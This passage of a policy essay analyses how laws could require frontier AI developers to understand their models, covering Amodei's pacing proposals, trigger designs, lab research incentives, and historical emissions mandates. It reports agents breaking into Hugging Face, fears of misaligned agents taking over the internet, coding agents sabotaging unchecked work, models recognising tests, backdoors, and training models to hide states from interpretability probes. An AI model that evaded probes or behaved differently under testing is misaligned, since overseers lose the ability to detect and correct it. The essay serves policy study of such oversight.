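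By June 2026 Amodei wanted binding third-party tests and a government power to block releases, modeled on aviation regulation. He said that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so Anthropic first supported disclosure to gather evidence for later laws. Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities convinced him that it was time for binding rules. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted new accusations that Anthropic was proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

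In September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, equally misaligned, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. The evidence that persuaded him therefore came largely from what agents did, although in 2025 he had expected it to come from interpretability.

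Dario Amodei proposed that each frontier company give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries coordinate their pace, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that EU law had already imposed much of this on the most capable models since August 2025.

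In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The speed limit would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic has promised to try 14 days, which Häggström (2026) calls inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

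None of these proposals would make interpretability compulsory. A company that barely used interpretability could have met the disclosure duty he wanted in 2025 with a single sentence. The tests he proposed in June would not require anyone to look inside a model. In November he wrote that control of a model depends partly on how well its developers can see what it is doing internally, but none of the five principles mentions interpretability. Embedded evaluators could ask to see a developer's interpretability results, but the developer would not have to produce any.

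Amodei's critics also doubt that a company should set the pace of a race it is competing in. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, asked for a slowdown. Two months later, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing AI twice as fast as the year before. Amodei may be sincere, but a law should not let developers decide when their own duties begin.

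### Four ways to start the duty

| When the duty starts | Who can delay it | How they can delay it |
|---|---|---|
| On a fixed date | The legislature, under pressure from developers | Amend the law before the date |
| When a model reaches a set capability | The developer, or evaluators with a long queue | Test without much effort, dispute the result, or leave the model waiting for evaluation |
| When independent tests show that interpretability tools work | Developers, or the body that judges the tools | Underfund the tools, keep models from outside researchers, or keep raising the standard |
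| Reporting at once, with a pass mark later | The regulator or developers | Never set the pass mark, or report figures that nobody can compare |

A fixed date gives developers time to hire auditors, and the requirement takes effect even if officials do nothing. Some fixed dates withstand lobbying better than others. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties but not the ones for the most capable models. A more basic weakness is that the date depends on a forecast. Suppose that in August 2026 a legislature had chosen 1 January 2029 to match the forecast of the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project. By November, that forecaster would have considered the date at least a year too late.

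A capability trigger takes effect sooner if progress is faster than expected and later if it is slower. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposed an early version for companies, in which a developer pauses some of its work whenever a model fails an evaluation for dangerous capabilities. But the trigger may leave too little time to prepare. If a developer needs 18 months to build a good auditing team and starts only when its finished model crosses the threshold, either the developer holds the model back for 18 months or the regulator relaxes the requirement. The law should therefore require developers to start preparing at a lower level of capability.

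Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, objects for a different reason to thresholds that block a model until its safeguards improve. He thinks the science of risk assessment is so immature that regulators and developers would end up disputing judgement calls. He prefers to cap the computation that companies use for AI research, although he agrees that governments need the power to block a model. A cap would slow development but wouldn't show whether anyone understood the resulting models, so an explainability requirement can't avoid these judgement calls.

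A readiness trigger would delay the requirement until it was possible to meet. For example, the duty might begin once auditors without access to the training data find 80% of planted flaws in two frontier models in two consecutive years. Automated auditors without that access still fall far short of 80%. Determining whether the trigger had been met would require standard measures for interpretability. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the US standards agency, NIST, could start developing them, but concedes that this might be premature.

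The readiness trigger also gives developers a reason to keep the tools immature. A laboratory that spends $100 million on a method that works will bring the duty into force for itself and all its competitors, whereas it could spend nothing and carry on as before. Developers also control most of the frontier models that researchers would need to test the tools on. An independent body could use open-weight models instead, but developers would argue that the results did not apply to theirs. A readiness trigger therefore needs a backstop date. If the tools are still not ready by then, the most capable models should face limits on their use, so that developers lose business by keeping the tools immature.

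Reporting can start immediately because it needs no agreed standard, and the reports would help officials set one. But developers choose what to report. Ball quotes Amodei admitting of Anthropic's own reports, which run to hundreds of pages, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The regulator should therefore specify the tests so that it can compare developers' results. Reporting could also remain the only requirement if officials want to avoid a dispute over the pass mark. A statute could prevent this by setting a provisional pass mark that takes effect after, say, three years unless the regulator replaces it.

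### What a two-year mistake would cost

Legislators will probably get the date wrong, so it matters which mistake is worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict duty costs society $60 billion a year by holding back useful models. If it begins two years before any test works, it prevents no harm, and the mistake costs

2 × $60 billion = $120 billion

Now suppose the duty begins two years after a working test exists. In each of those years there is a 1% chance that a hidden flaw in a covered model will cause a disaster costing $10 trillion, and the test would have prevented 30% of such disasters. The expected cost of starting late is

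2 × 0.01 × 0.30 × $10 trillion = $60 billion

On these numbers it is worse to start too early. If the annual chance of disaster is 5%, the cost of starting late rises to $300 billion and the answer reverses. The two mistakes are equally costly when

annual chance of disaster = $60 billion / (0.30 × $10 trillion) = 2%

The answer depends mainly on the chance of disaster, because people disagree about it far more than about the other numbers. Someone who shares Christiano's fear of a takeover within a year would probably put the chance well above 2%, while a sceptic might choose 0.01%. Estimates of the yearly cost of delay are unlikely to differ by a factor of hundreds.

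Besides reducing profits, a strict requirement could hold back models that help find cures. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But $10 trillion is also far too low an estimate of the harm from a disaster from which humanity never recovers, and a higher figure would favour an early start.

Legislators can also change the answer by asking for less. Suppose a duty to declare assumptions and report test results costs $1 billion a year and prevents 5% of disasters. It is then better to start it early if the annual chance of disaster is above

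$1 billion / (0.05 × $10 trillion) = 0.2%

Someone who puts the chance at 0.5% should therefore oppose an early start for the strict duty but support one for the light duty. Legislators who are unsure could start the reporting duties on a fixed, early date, require planted-flaw exercises when a model reaches a set capability, and impose a pass mark only when independent tests show that the tools work, with a backstop date.

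### Spending a lead on interpretability

The example leaves out competitors, who could keep working while a developer waits. In 2025, Amodei argued that the United States could accept some delay if it was far enough ahead. He thought that well-enforced controls on chip exports could give democracies a lead of one or two years over China, and that they could use part of it to get interpretability ready. He considered this worthwhile because interpretability was advancing so quickly. By his account, researchers had learned within the past year to identify millions of concepts in a model and to trace its reasoning. If China and the United States reached powerful AI at the same time, he expected competitive pressure to make any slowdown impossible.

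Many people object that competition with China already rules out delay, and some who want a slowdown also doubt that the US lead is long enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and that the US lead over China is "nowhere near that long". CA23 (2026), a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's own lead in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* and expects the company to end up with less than a month for alignment research.

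A law would help with competition between American companies because it would bind them all at once. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies want the US government to support an international system for slowing development, and that no laboratory can slow down alone without falling behind. If every American developer had to run the same planted-flaw exercise, none would lose ground to another by doing it properly, though they could still lose ground to Chinese developers. Amodei's latest reply, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), is that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

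Whether a lead is long enough to accommodate an explainability requirement depends on how long the requirement takes to meet. Lifland estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, applied to every model improvement from January 2027, would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. He stresses that both figures are very uncertain. A planted-flaw exercise should have a similar effect if it took as long and developers had to finish it before using a new model to build its successors. A six-month lead would cover that delay.

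Waiting for a reliable scan could take years, which would use up even the two-year lead Amodei hoped for. The objection about China is therefore strong against a law that halts development until interpretability matures, but much weaker against one that requires two or three months of auditing. A longer halt would probably need China's agreement. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it can without losing the race.

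## How would the requirement change what labs spend on research?

The requirement would lead a lab to spend more on interpretability only if the lab expected the spending to help it release a product and had no cheaper way to get the same result. Labs already fund some interpretability research, so the law's effect would be limited to what they spend beyond what they would have spent anyway.

### Who pays for interpretability now

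AI companies rarely publish what they spend on a single research team, but start-ups announce what they raise. The interpretability start-up Goodfire raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. An earlier round raised $50 million from investors including Anthropic, according to its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Together, the two rounds equal 2% of the minimum $10 billion that a developer would have to spend on AI development in three years to fall in the top tier of the FRONTIER Act.

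Public funding is harder to add up. In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, a submission to the US government, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) asked that existing programmes at the National Science Foundation, the Department of Energy and the military research agency DARPA make interpretability a priority, which suggests that it was not one at the time. Bau and McGrath would benefit from such funding, since Bau directs a research facility that the submission recommends and McGrath co-founded Goodfire. Non-profits also work in the field, including Transluce, which audits frontier models under contract to laboratories and governments.

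Labs have commercial reasons to invest in interpretability even without a legal requirement. Anthropic used interpretability tools to find out why Claude Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian, a fault that would have annoyed customers. Labs also lose sales because their models are opaque. Amodei wrote in 2025 that opacity legally prevents the use of AI models in some mortgage assessments, because lenders must be able to explain their decisions. He said Anthropic would try to gain an advantage in industries that value explanations, and told competitors who disliked the idea to invest more in interpretability themselves.

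Scientists are another group of potential customers. Bau and colleagues report that researchers extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters, and that other researchers are looking for biological insights inside a model of DNA. Reputation matters as well, because a company looks more responsible if it can show how it checked a model.

These motives favour some kinds of understanding over others. A mortgage lender will pay for a faithful explanation of each refusal, but few customers will pay to find out whether a coding agent would sabotage software if nobody checked its work. A rare hidden flaw doesn't affect their daily business, and much of the damage would fall on other people. The Federation of American Scientists argues for public funding on the related ground that companies tend to neglect risky research without quick commercial returns.

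Laboratories may also invest too little because their competitors can use the results. *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1962 argument that companies underinvest in inventions because others can copy them. Cammarata's essay on readable neurons, for example, is public, so any of Goodfire's competitors can learn from it. Suppose a new method costs $100 million to develop and would save each of five laboratories $40 million. Together they would save $200 million, but no laboratory would pay for the method alone, and each would prefer to wait for another to develop and publish it.

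Outside researchers could do more of this work if they had access to the best models. According to Bau and colleagues, research on the internals of reasoning models in early 2025 focused on China's DeepSeek R1. OpenAI's reasoning models were older and better, but OpenAI did not let outsiders examine their internal computations.

### When extra spending pays

Suppose a developer must pass a test of understanding before release. Let p be its chance of passing, V the value of the release, and e the chance that the regulator really does block a model that fails. The developer earns nothing only if it fails and the regulator enforces the rule, so on average the release is worth

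V × (1 − e × (1 − p))

If extra research costs C and raises the chance of passing by Δp, it pays when

Δp × V × e > C

In an invented example, $100 million of extra research raises a lab's chance of passing from 20% to 50%, and releasing the model is worth $5 billion. If the chance of enforcement is 10%, the expected gain is 0.30 × $5 billion × 0.10 = $150 million, more than the research costs. At a 5% chance, the expected gain is $75 million, less than the research costs. The lab breaks even when the chance of enforcement is about 6.7%.

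So even a weakly enforced rule could lead developers to spend a lot on research if failing meant losing the whole value of a release. But a developer that fails will usually fix something and try again. If failing only delays the release, at a cost of $1 billion, the same research pays for itself only when the chance of enforcement is above 33%.

The return on research also falls as the developer spends more. If another $100 million would raise the chance of passing from 50% to 60%, it would be worth spending only if the chance of enforcement were at least 20%. But research that helps with three releases instead of one is worth three times as much. The law can encourage such research by keeping its tests similar from year to year, although a test that never changes is easier to game.

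More spending may not produce much more research at first. If labs all tried to hire from the same small group of experienced researchers, salaries would rise before the number of researchers did. AI agents could ease the shortage by doing some of the work. A lab might also pay for interpretability by cutting other safety research, leaving its total safety spending unchanged.

### If every laboratory fails

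Whether a regulator enforces the requirement against one developer depends partly on whether other developers pass. If one of five developers fails, the regulator can block its model and customers can buy another. If all five fail, enforcement would keep every new frontier model off the market, and customers, investors and the developers themselves would press for a waiver, as companies in other industries have done.

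Suppose the regulator has a 50% chance of blocking a failed model if some competitor has passed, but only a 5% chance if nobody has. A laboratory that was sure a competitor would pass would gain $750 million from the $100 million of research, but one that expected its competitors to fail would gain only $75 million, so it would not do the research. The others would reason the same way, and all of them would probably fail and get waivers without any agreement between them.

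With these numbers, it takes only a small chance of a competitor passing to make the research worthwhile. If q is that chance, the research pays when

0.05 + 0.45 × q > 0.067

which is true when q is above about 4%. A single company with a reputation for good interpretability research could therefore push the others to invest. But the laboratories' results are unlikely to be independent, because they all draw on the same science. If no method can yet pass the test, q is close to zero and the rule creates little pressure.

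A smaller penalty can help, because a regulator is more likely to impose it. The regulator might limit a failed model's use instead of blocking it. If such limits cost the developer $1 billion and the regulator has a 50% chance of imposing them, the research is worth 0.30 × $1 billion × 0.50 = $150 million to the developer. A 10% chance of losing the full $5 billion creates the same incentive.

A legislature could also put a price on waivers. Suppose the regulator blocks 5% of failed models and grants waivers to the rest for a fee of $200 million each. The research would then be worth

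0.30 × (0.05 × $5 billion + 0.95 × $0.2 billion) = $132 million

which is more than its cost. The fees could pay for research outside the laboratories. The risk is that developers and officials would come to treat the fee as an ordinary cost of doing business, so the law should raise it each time the same company asks for a waiver.

### Cheaper ways to pass

A developer can improve its position without understanding its model any better. The table uses the invented numbers from before, with a 10% chance of enforcement.

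| What the laboratory pays for | Cost | Effect | Expected gain | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability research | $100 million | Chance of passing rises from 20% to 50% | $150 million | $50 million |
| Training the model to look clean | $5 million | Chance of passing rises from 20% to 50% | $150 million | $145 million |
| Lobbying | $20 million | Chance of enforcement falls from 10% to 4% | $240 million | $220 million |

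The mildest way to game the requirement is to do research aimed only at passing the test. If outsiders always plant flaws by fine-tuning a finished model, a lab could build a tool that detects traces of fine-tuning. The tool would score well on the planted flaws but reveal nothing about flaws that arise during ordinary training. Outsiders can make this harder by changing their methods every year without warning.

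A worse response is to train the model against the tools. Suppose a probe detects when the bank's coding agent has noticed that nobody is checking its work. The developer could keep training the agent until the probe stopped detecting this. The agent might have stopped tracking whether anyone was checking, or it might represent the same information in a form the probe can't detect. Either way, the developer would get a clean result but would have damaged a tool it needed.

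Banning all use of interpretability in training would go too far, because developers need to fix the faults they find, such as the training examples that led Claude to reply in Russian. A law could instead require developers to record every interpretability tool they used to guide training, and let the regulator test the model with different tools.

In the table, training the model to look clean is $95 million more profitable than honest research. If inspectors catch one case in five, the fine for cheating would have to exceed $475 million to remove that advantage. The largest state fines, at $3 million per violation, are far too small. The EU maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover would be enough only for companies with a turnover of at least about $16 billion.

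A third response is secrecy, because a lab that knows how to pass has a reason to keep its method to itself, especially if a competitor's failure would leave it with the market. The public would then lose many of the benefits of the research. A lab might also avoid looking for some flaws if finding one would force it to delay a release. The law can reduce this problem by penalising developers for failing to search and giving them time to fix the flaws they find.

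Lobbying has the highest return in the table, and it also weakens the incentive to do research. Once lobbying has cut the chance of enforcement to 4%, the $100 million of research is worth only $60 million. Lobbying helps every laboratory, so the companies can share the cost through a trade association. They could push for a slightly easier set of planted flaws, or a definition of "pass" that counts partial explanations, without openly opposing the requirement. Either change could be worth as much to them as repeal and would attract much less attention.

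### What the economic models predict

Two economic models predict how companies would respond to explainability rules. Both concern companies, such as lenders, that use AI to make decisions about people, and neither includes the cost of inventing new interpretability methods.

Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, also known as *Sell Me the Blackbox!*, modelled two companies competing to sell an AI-based product. Each company chooses how much to explain, then the quality of its product, then its price. A customer's benefit is

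θ × quality − price − t × (1 − ξ) × distance

Here θ is how much the customer cares about quality, and ξ is the share of the decision that the company explains, from 0 to 1. Distance measures how badly the company's style of explanation suits the customer, and t is how much a bad fit matters. In the model, every customer buys from one of the two companies, and explanations cost nothing to produce, don't make the AI less accurate, and don't help anyone copy it.

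Even under these generous assumptions, full explanation can do harm. As ξ approaches 1, the last term disappears and the companies lose one of the differences between them. If their products are also of similar quality, they have to compete on price, which lowers their profits. In some cases both lose money and leave the market, which hurts the customers the rule was supposed to help.

Mohammadi and colleagues still found that requiring explanations generally leaves society better off, or no worse off, provided the regulator picks the right level of explanation, which is sometimes below 100%. Where customers care much more about quality than explanations, both companies would explain voluntarily, so a requirement would add nothing.

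The model also predicts that unregulated companies hold back information even when explaining is free. If customers care mainly about explanations and the two companies explain in different ways, both choose

ξ = 1 − 1 / (36 × β × t)

where β measures how expensive quality is. With β × t at 0.25, for example, each company explains about 89% of a decision. This is a warning for anyone who hopes to solve the problem with subsidies alone, since making interpretability cheaper would not remove a company's reasons for keeping some information back. The version that Mohammadi and colleagues published in *Marketing Science* in 2025 takes AI accuracy into account and has the policymaker maximise customers' benefit, and partial explanation can still be the outcome in an unregulated market.

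These results are a reasonable argument against requiring lenders to explain everything. They apply much less to frontier models, because the economic model includes only companies and their customers. A coding agent that escaped control could harm people who had never bought anything from its developer, and avoiding that harm could easily be worth more than the lost profits.

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, studied a lender that wants the most accurate credit score and a regulator that might also want a smaller gap between racial groups. The lender's model is too complex for the regulator to read in full, so the regulator sees only a simple summary of how the score depends on a few variables, and can set rules only about that summary.

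In their main case, the lender builds

final model = the regulator's choice for the explained part + the lender's own choice for the rest

Suppose a regulator sees a summary that shows how a lender's credit score uses past defaults but not how it uses home-equity loans. The lender will treat past defaults exactly as the regulator wants and home-equity loans however it likes. A lab tested on how well it understands its model would have a similar incentive to spend on whatever the test measures and neglect everything else.

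A regulator could allow only models simple enough to read in full. Blattner and colleagues proved that, when the regulator and the developer want different predictions for the same people, this restriction is better for the regulator only if their disagreement is harder to summarise than the regulator's own ideal model. Otherwise, the regulator does better by allowing complex models and designing the summary around the disagreement. For example, a regulator worried about racial gaps should look at the variables that best predict a person's race, even if other variables explain more of the score.

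They tested this on about 300,000 US credit files, using 518 variables to predict credit card default. The regulator's summary covered only five variables. Each lender approved anyone with a predicted repayment chance of at least 85%.

| Lender's model | Gap in approval rates between majority and minority applicants | Mean squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no rule | 4.5 points | 0.093 |
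| Simple enough to read in full | 1.8 points | 0.110 |
| Complex, with a general summary | 0.9 points | 0.103 |
| Complex, with a summary aimed at the racial gap | About zero | 0.103 |

The complex model with a targeted summary therefore had a smaller gap and fewer errors than the simple model. This supports asking developers narrow questions about specific dangers rather than requiring them to explain as much of the model as possible.

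This result is hard to apply to frontier models, though. The credit regulator knew in advance what it and the lender disagreed about, and both worked with a fixed list of variables. Nobody has a list of the goals a frontier model might have acquired, so a regulator can target only the dangers it has already thought of.

### Paying for research and opening up models

Governments can also support interpretability without requiring developers to pass a test. The lightest option is to make companies disclose how they use interpretability before each release. Amodei favoured this in 2025 because companies could learn from each other and the public could see which of them behaved more responsibly. Disclosure would reward good work through reputation and partly counteract secrecy. But the Federation of American Scientists doubts that disclosure would be enough to rank companies' efforts, and reputation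 is a weak incentive if nobody can tell which companies are doing better work.

The same memo proposes several ways to pay for research directly. Grants and prizes would fund researchers anywhere. Tax credits would go to companies that do the research, or to businesses that adopt interpretable AI. Under an advance market commitment, the government promises to buy a product if somebody develops it, so taxpayers pay only for success. The memo also recommends agreements in which government security experts look for weaknesses in AI systems and interpretability researchers help to fix them.

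Subsidies can make a weak rule more effective. At a 5% chance of enforcement, the $100 million of research in the earlier example was worth only $75 million to the laboratory. A 30% tax credit would cut the cost to $70 million, less than the research is worth to the laboratory. But it is hard to decide which research should qualify, and a laboratory could relabel ordinary debugging as interpretability research to claim the credit for work it would have done anyway. A prize for finding planted flaws avoids this problem because it is paid only when the flaws are found.

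Government purchasing could also create a market for better-understood models. The memo suggests treating poor understanding of a system as part of its cost. Suppose an agency can buy an opaque model for $40 million or a better-understood one for $45 million. If officials put the risk of the opaque model at $10 million, the better-understood model is the better deal. Officials would need a way to compare how well developers understand their models, which is currently difficult, according to the memo.

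The Trump administration's AI Action Plan belongs with these funding proposals. Public funding has a clear advantage while no good test exists, because it can begin immediately and doesn't depend on enforcement. It also pays for results that anyone can use, the kind of work that companies neglect. But it cannot make a lab apply those results to its own models.

Researchers also need models to study. Upadhyay and colleagues at the AI company Martian propose small, open "analog" models trained on a frontier model's data. The developer would have to publish an analog within one to three months of releasing the frontier model. The analog would have 0.5–5% as many weights and would be trained further on the large model's outputs before publication.

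They estimate the cost at about $93,000 for an analog with 8 billion weights, or roughly 0.1% of the cost of training the frontier model. That looks far too low if the developer trains the analog on the same data as the frontier model. The bank's model in the earlier example had 500 billion weights and learned from 15 trillion tokens. Training an 8-billion-weight analog on all those tokens takes 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10^23 operations. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 500,000 hours, which costs roughly $6 million at the hourly price behind their estimate, though a frontier developer could still easily afford that.

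A more serious doubt is whether findings from an analog apply to the original. Upadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed a planted backdoor from a model with half a billion weights by adjusting its activations. The researchers then converted the adjustment for use in models three to six times larger, where it reduced the backdoor's success rate from nearly 100% to under 5%. Under the proposal, however, the frontier model would be 20 to 200 times larger than its analog. Upadhyay and colleagues accept that some behaviour may appear only at the larger scale.

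Bau and colleagues suggest giving researchers access to the full model without letting them copy it. In their National Deep Inference Fabric, researchers send code to a secure system that holds the weights, and the code can read and change the model's activations as the model produces an answer. This avoids the doubt about analogs and would let academics test tools on the models that matter most. Developers would have to trust the system's security, and they would probably resist opening their newest models to it. A legal duty to provide such access might do more for outside research than a much larger grant programme for work on weaker models.

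### Private verifiers and liability

Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed private verifiers would judge the largest developers' safeguards. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) sets out a more ambitious version, which she developed with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The government would set the required results, such as an AI model adding nothing to the risk of a biological attack. It would then license several private regulators to work out the technical requirements and check that developers met them. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete for customers.

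The requirement could attract investment that the laboratories would not make themselves. A private regulator that developed a faster or cheaper way to examine a model could win more customers, so investors would have a reason to fund it. Interpretability start-ups would also gain buyers who could not stay in business without their tools.

Regulators could also compete for customers by being lenient. Under Hadfield's proposal, the government would revoke the licence of any regulator whose methods failed to deliver the required results, leaving it with no market share. The threat is credible because developers could move to another licensed regulator, so the government can punish a bad regulator without taking every model off the market. This partly avoids the waiver problem. Hadfield accepts that the whole scheme depends on the government's ability to supervise the private regulators, but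 she expects that to be easier than supervising AI developers directly.

Her plan relies on officials being able to measure results even if they don't know the best method. That works for chatbot errors or car accidents, which happen often enough to count, but it works badly for hidden goals because a careless regulator's record would look as good as a careful one's until the first disaster. The government could fix this by sending each private regulator models with planted flaws and basing its licence on how many it finds. Investors would then know what kind of tool to pay for, although private regulators could aim their research at the test, as laboratories can.

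Hadfield also proposes a confidential national register of frontier models, in which developers would tell the government what they know about each model's abilities and risks. Businesses would face penalties for buying an unregistered model, much as employers do for hiring someone without permission to work. If the government suspended a model's registration, businesses would have to stop using it, even if a foreign company had developed it. Because suspension would be a quick and cheap way to stop sales, it would make enforcement more likely and so raise the return on research.

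Even without a test, liability gives a developer a reason to look for flaws, because it must pay for the harm its model causes. Suppose a hidden flaw has a 2% chance of causing $20 billion of damage, and $100 million of research would halve that chance. The research would save the developer an expected $200 million in compensation. If victims could prove their case only half the time, the saving would drop to $100 million and the developer would break even.

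The incentive is weakest for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Research that lowered the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $10 billion to society. A developer worth $500 billion could lose at most that amount, so it would value the same research at only $500 million. Requiring insurance would help a little, but no insurer could cover losses on that scale.

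Blattner and colleagues also point out that penalties imposed after harm often come late, and that a regulator who sees only the outcome can't easily tell a bad decision from bad luck. Companies that dislike risk may then become too cautious. The researchers think the best policy would usually combine such penalties with checks before use.

Liability could even discourage research if a victim's lawyers could use a developer's own findings to prove it knew about a flaw, because the developer might decide it was safer not to look. Courts or legislators could reverse that incentive by treating failure to search reasonably for flaws as negligence, and by reducing damages for developers that searched properly, reported what they found and acted on it.

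## What happened when regulators demanded what industry could not yet do?

A calculation with invented numbers can show when a laboratory ought to fund interpretability research, but not whether companies respond to demanding rules that way. US regulators have tried such rules on cars, power plants and drugs, and economists have had decades to measure the results. The rules worked best when engineers already had a promising method that was too expensive or too unfinished to sell.

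The National Academies' *Co-evolution of Technology and Emissions Standards* defines a technology-forcing standard as a limit that companies must meet by a set date, using any technology they like, when some technology has already worked in experiments or pilot projects. A duty to find planted flaws would fit this definition, since auditors have found some of them, but a duty to explain all of a frontier model's behaviour would not, because nobody has done that even in a laboratory.

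### Cleaner cars

In 1970, Congress required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel by 1975, and 90% less nitrogen oxides by 1976. It set limits in grams per mile and left the method to the carmakers, though nobody was sure how they would do it. Senator Edmund Muskie, the law's chief sponsor, said Congress would be asking industries to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time".

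The carmakers fought for more time and got it. According to Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art*, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could suspend the limits for one year, and the agency held hearings on suspending them between 1972 and 1975. Cars built for 1975 had to meet weaker, intermediate limits. In 1977 Congress postponed the full cuts to 1980 and 1981. It also relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile, which lowered the required cut from 90% to about 75%.

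Catalytic converters spread quickly. No new car had one in 1974, but 83% did in 1975 and all did by 1980. Lead in petrol damaged the converters, so regulators also had to get unleaded petrol into filling stations. An explainability requirement may also need a supporting rule, such as a duty to keep training data searchable for auditors.

Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, counted 2,098 emission-control patents that companies applied for between 1970 and 1998. Applications rose sharply in the early 1970s, then fell and stayed below 50 a year until the late 1980s, when regulators began tightening the limits again. The researchers conclude that the rules caused much of this invention. They report that the 90% cut added about $746 to the cost of a car.

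Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues, in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, found that new US cars now emit over 99% less air pollution per mile than when standards began in the 1960s. They attribute between half and all of the fall to the standards, based on comparisons between California and the rest of the country and between different types of vehicle.

They also found that the standards were not cost-effective. Most of the pollution comes from cars more than 10 to 15 years old, which the standards barely affect, and stricter limits on new cars encourage people to keep old ones longer. A strict rule for new AI models could likewise keep customers on older models that nobody has audited.

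Much of the invention came from outside the big carmakers. In 1969 the US government sued the three Detroit companies for colluding to suppress emission-control technology, according to Hart's 2018 research review, *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* A case study by Tao identifies Johnson Matthey, a precious-metals company new to the car industry, as the key innovator in catalytic converters. While Detroit executives were calling the 1975 limits impossible, Honda and Toyo Kogyo (now Mazda) had already met them in EPA tests, according to *I Think I Can't, I Think I Can't…*, an opinion column by the campaigner Nader that cites official results. Once one company has passed a test, others find it much harder to get a waiver by claiming the test is impossible to pass.

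General Motors and Ford invested heavily to meet the rule, but Chrysler may not have, because it expected regulators not to enforce it. Hudson's *Regulator credibility* attributes this suggestion to the economists David Gerard and Lester Lave.

The same carmakers faced another technology-forcing rule at the same time, this one for airbags. Road-safety regulators required front seats to have protection that worked without a seat belt, in practice an airbag, by July 1973. Airbags did not become compulsory for nearly 20 years. Gerard and Lave attribute the difference to who could grant a delay. The safety agency could postpone its own deadline, whereas the EPA needed an act of Congress for any delay beyond its one-year suspension. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, think this explanation neglects the engineering, because two technologies can both be on the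 market by the deadline without being equally ready. Both factors probably mattered. An AI regulator that could postpone its own pass mark would face the same pressure to delay as the safety agency.

Car emissions differ from AI in two important ways. First, an inspector can measure what comes out of an exhaust pipe, although carmakers can cheat even on that test. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test, and the scandal cost the company $22 billion. Second, a frontier model may learn to recognise tests without anybody writing such software, so its developer could be deceived as badly as the regulator.

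The second difference is speed. Catalytic converters arrived five years after the law, and the last of the postponed limits took effect after 11 years. If an explainability law passed by Congress in 2027 followed the same timetable, the first results would come in 2032 and the full standard in 2038. AI agents could speed up the research, but the models would also be changing and might become more dangerous each year, which petrol engines did not do while engineers worked on the exhaust.

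### Battery cars before the batteries were ready

California can set stricter car standards than the federal government if it obtains a waiver. In 1990, its Air Resources Board ordered the largest carmakers to ensure that zero-emission vehicles made up 2% of their sales in the state by 1998 and 10% by 2003. In practice this meant battery cars. General Motors had a well-known prototype, but batteries were heavy and expensive, and they gave cars a short range.

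Vergis and Mehta, in *Technology Innovation and Policy*, describe how the board repeatedly retreated from its targets. In 1995 a panel of experts told the board that the available batteries would not satisfy drivers and that better ones were perhaps 15 years away. The board dropped its targets for 1998 to 2001, and in return the carmakers agreed to put some battery cars on the road and continue their research. A second panel found in 2000 that batteries still cost far too much, so the board let carmakers meet part of the target with hybrids. Carmakers then sued, and a court stopped the board from enforcing the revised rule for 2003 and 2004 models. According to the TransportPolicy.net guide *California*, the board made further changes in 2003 and 2008, then brought back more demanding long-term targets in 2012.

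Researchers disagree about what the rule achieved. Hart describes a decade of lobbying and litigation with little new vehicle development. The Public Policy Institute of California (2007) found that the rule had little effect on private companies' progress with the cost or performance of battery cars. Vergis and Mehta are more positive, partly because electric-vehicle patents, which were falling by about one a year before 1991, rose by about 20 a year from 1992 to 1998.

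Both sides could be right, because a company can patent many ideas without making a cheap battery. The patents are also hard to credit to the rule alone, because public funding grew over the same period. Government funding for electric and hybrid vehicle technology rose from $18 million in 1990 to $100 million in 2000, and the US energy department put $130 million into a battery consortium, which carmakers and utilities matched. Vergis and Mehta think the rule focused this spending. If an explainability requirement arrived together with large research grants, it would be just as hard to tell how much of any progress was due to the requirement.

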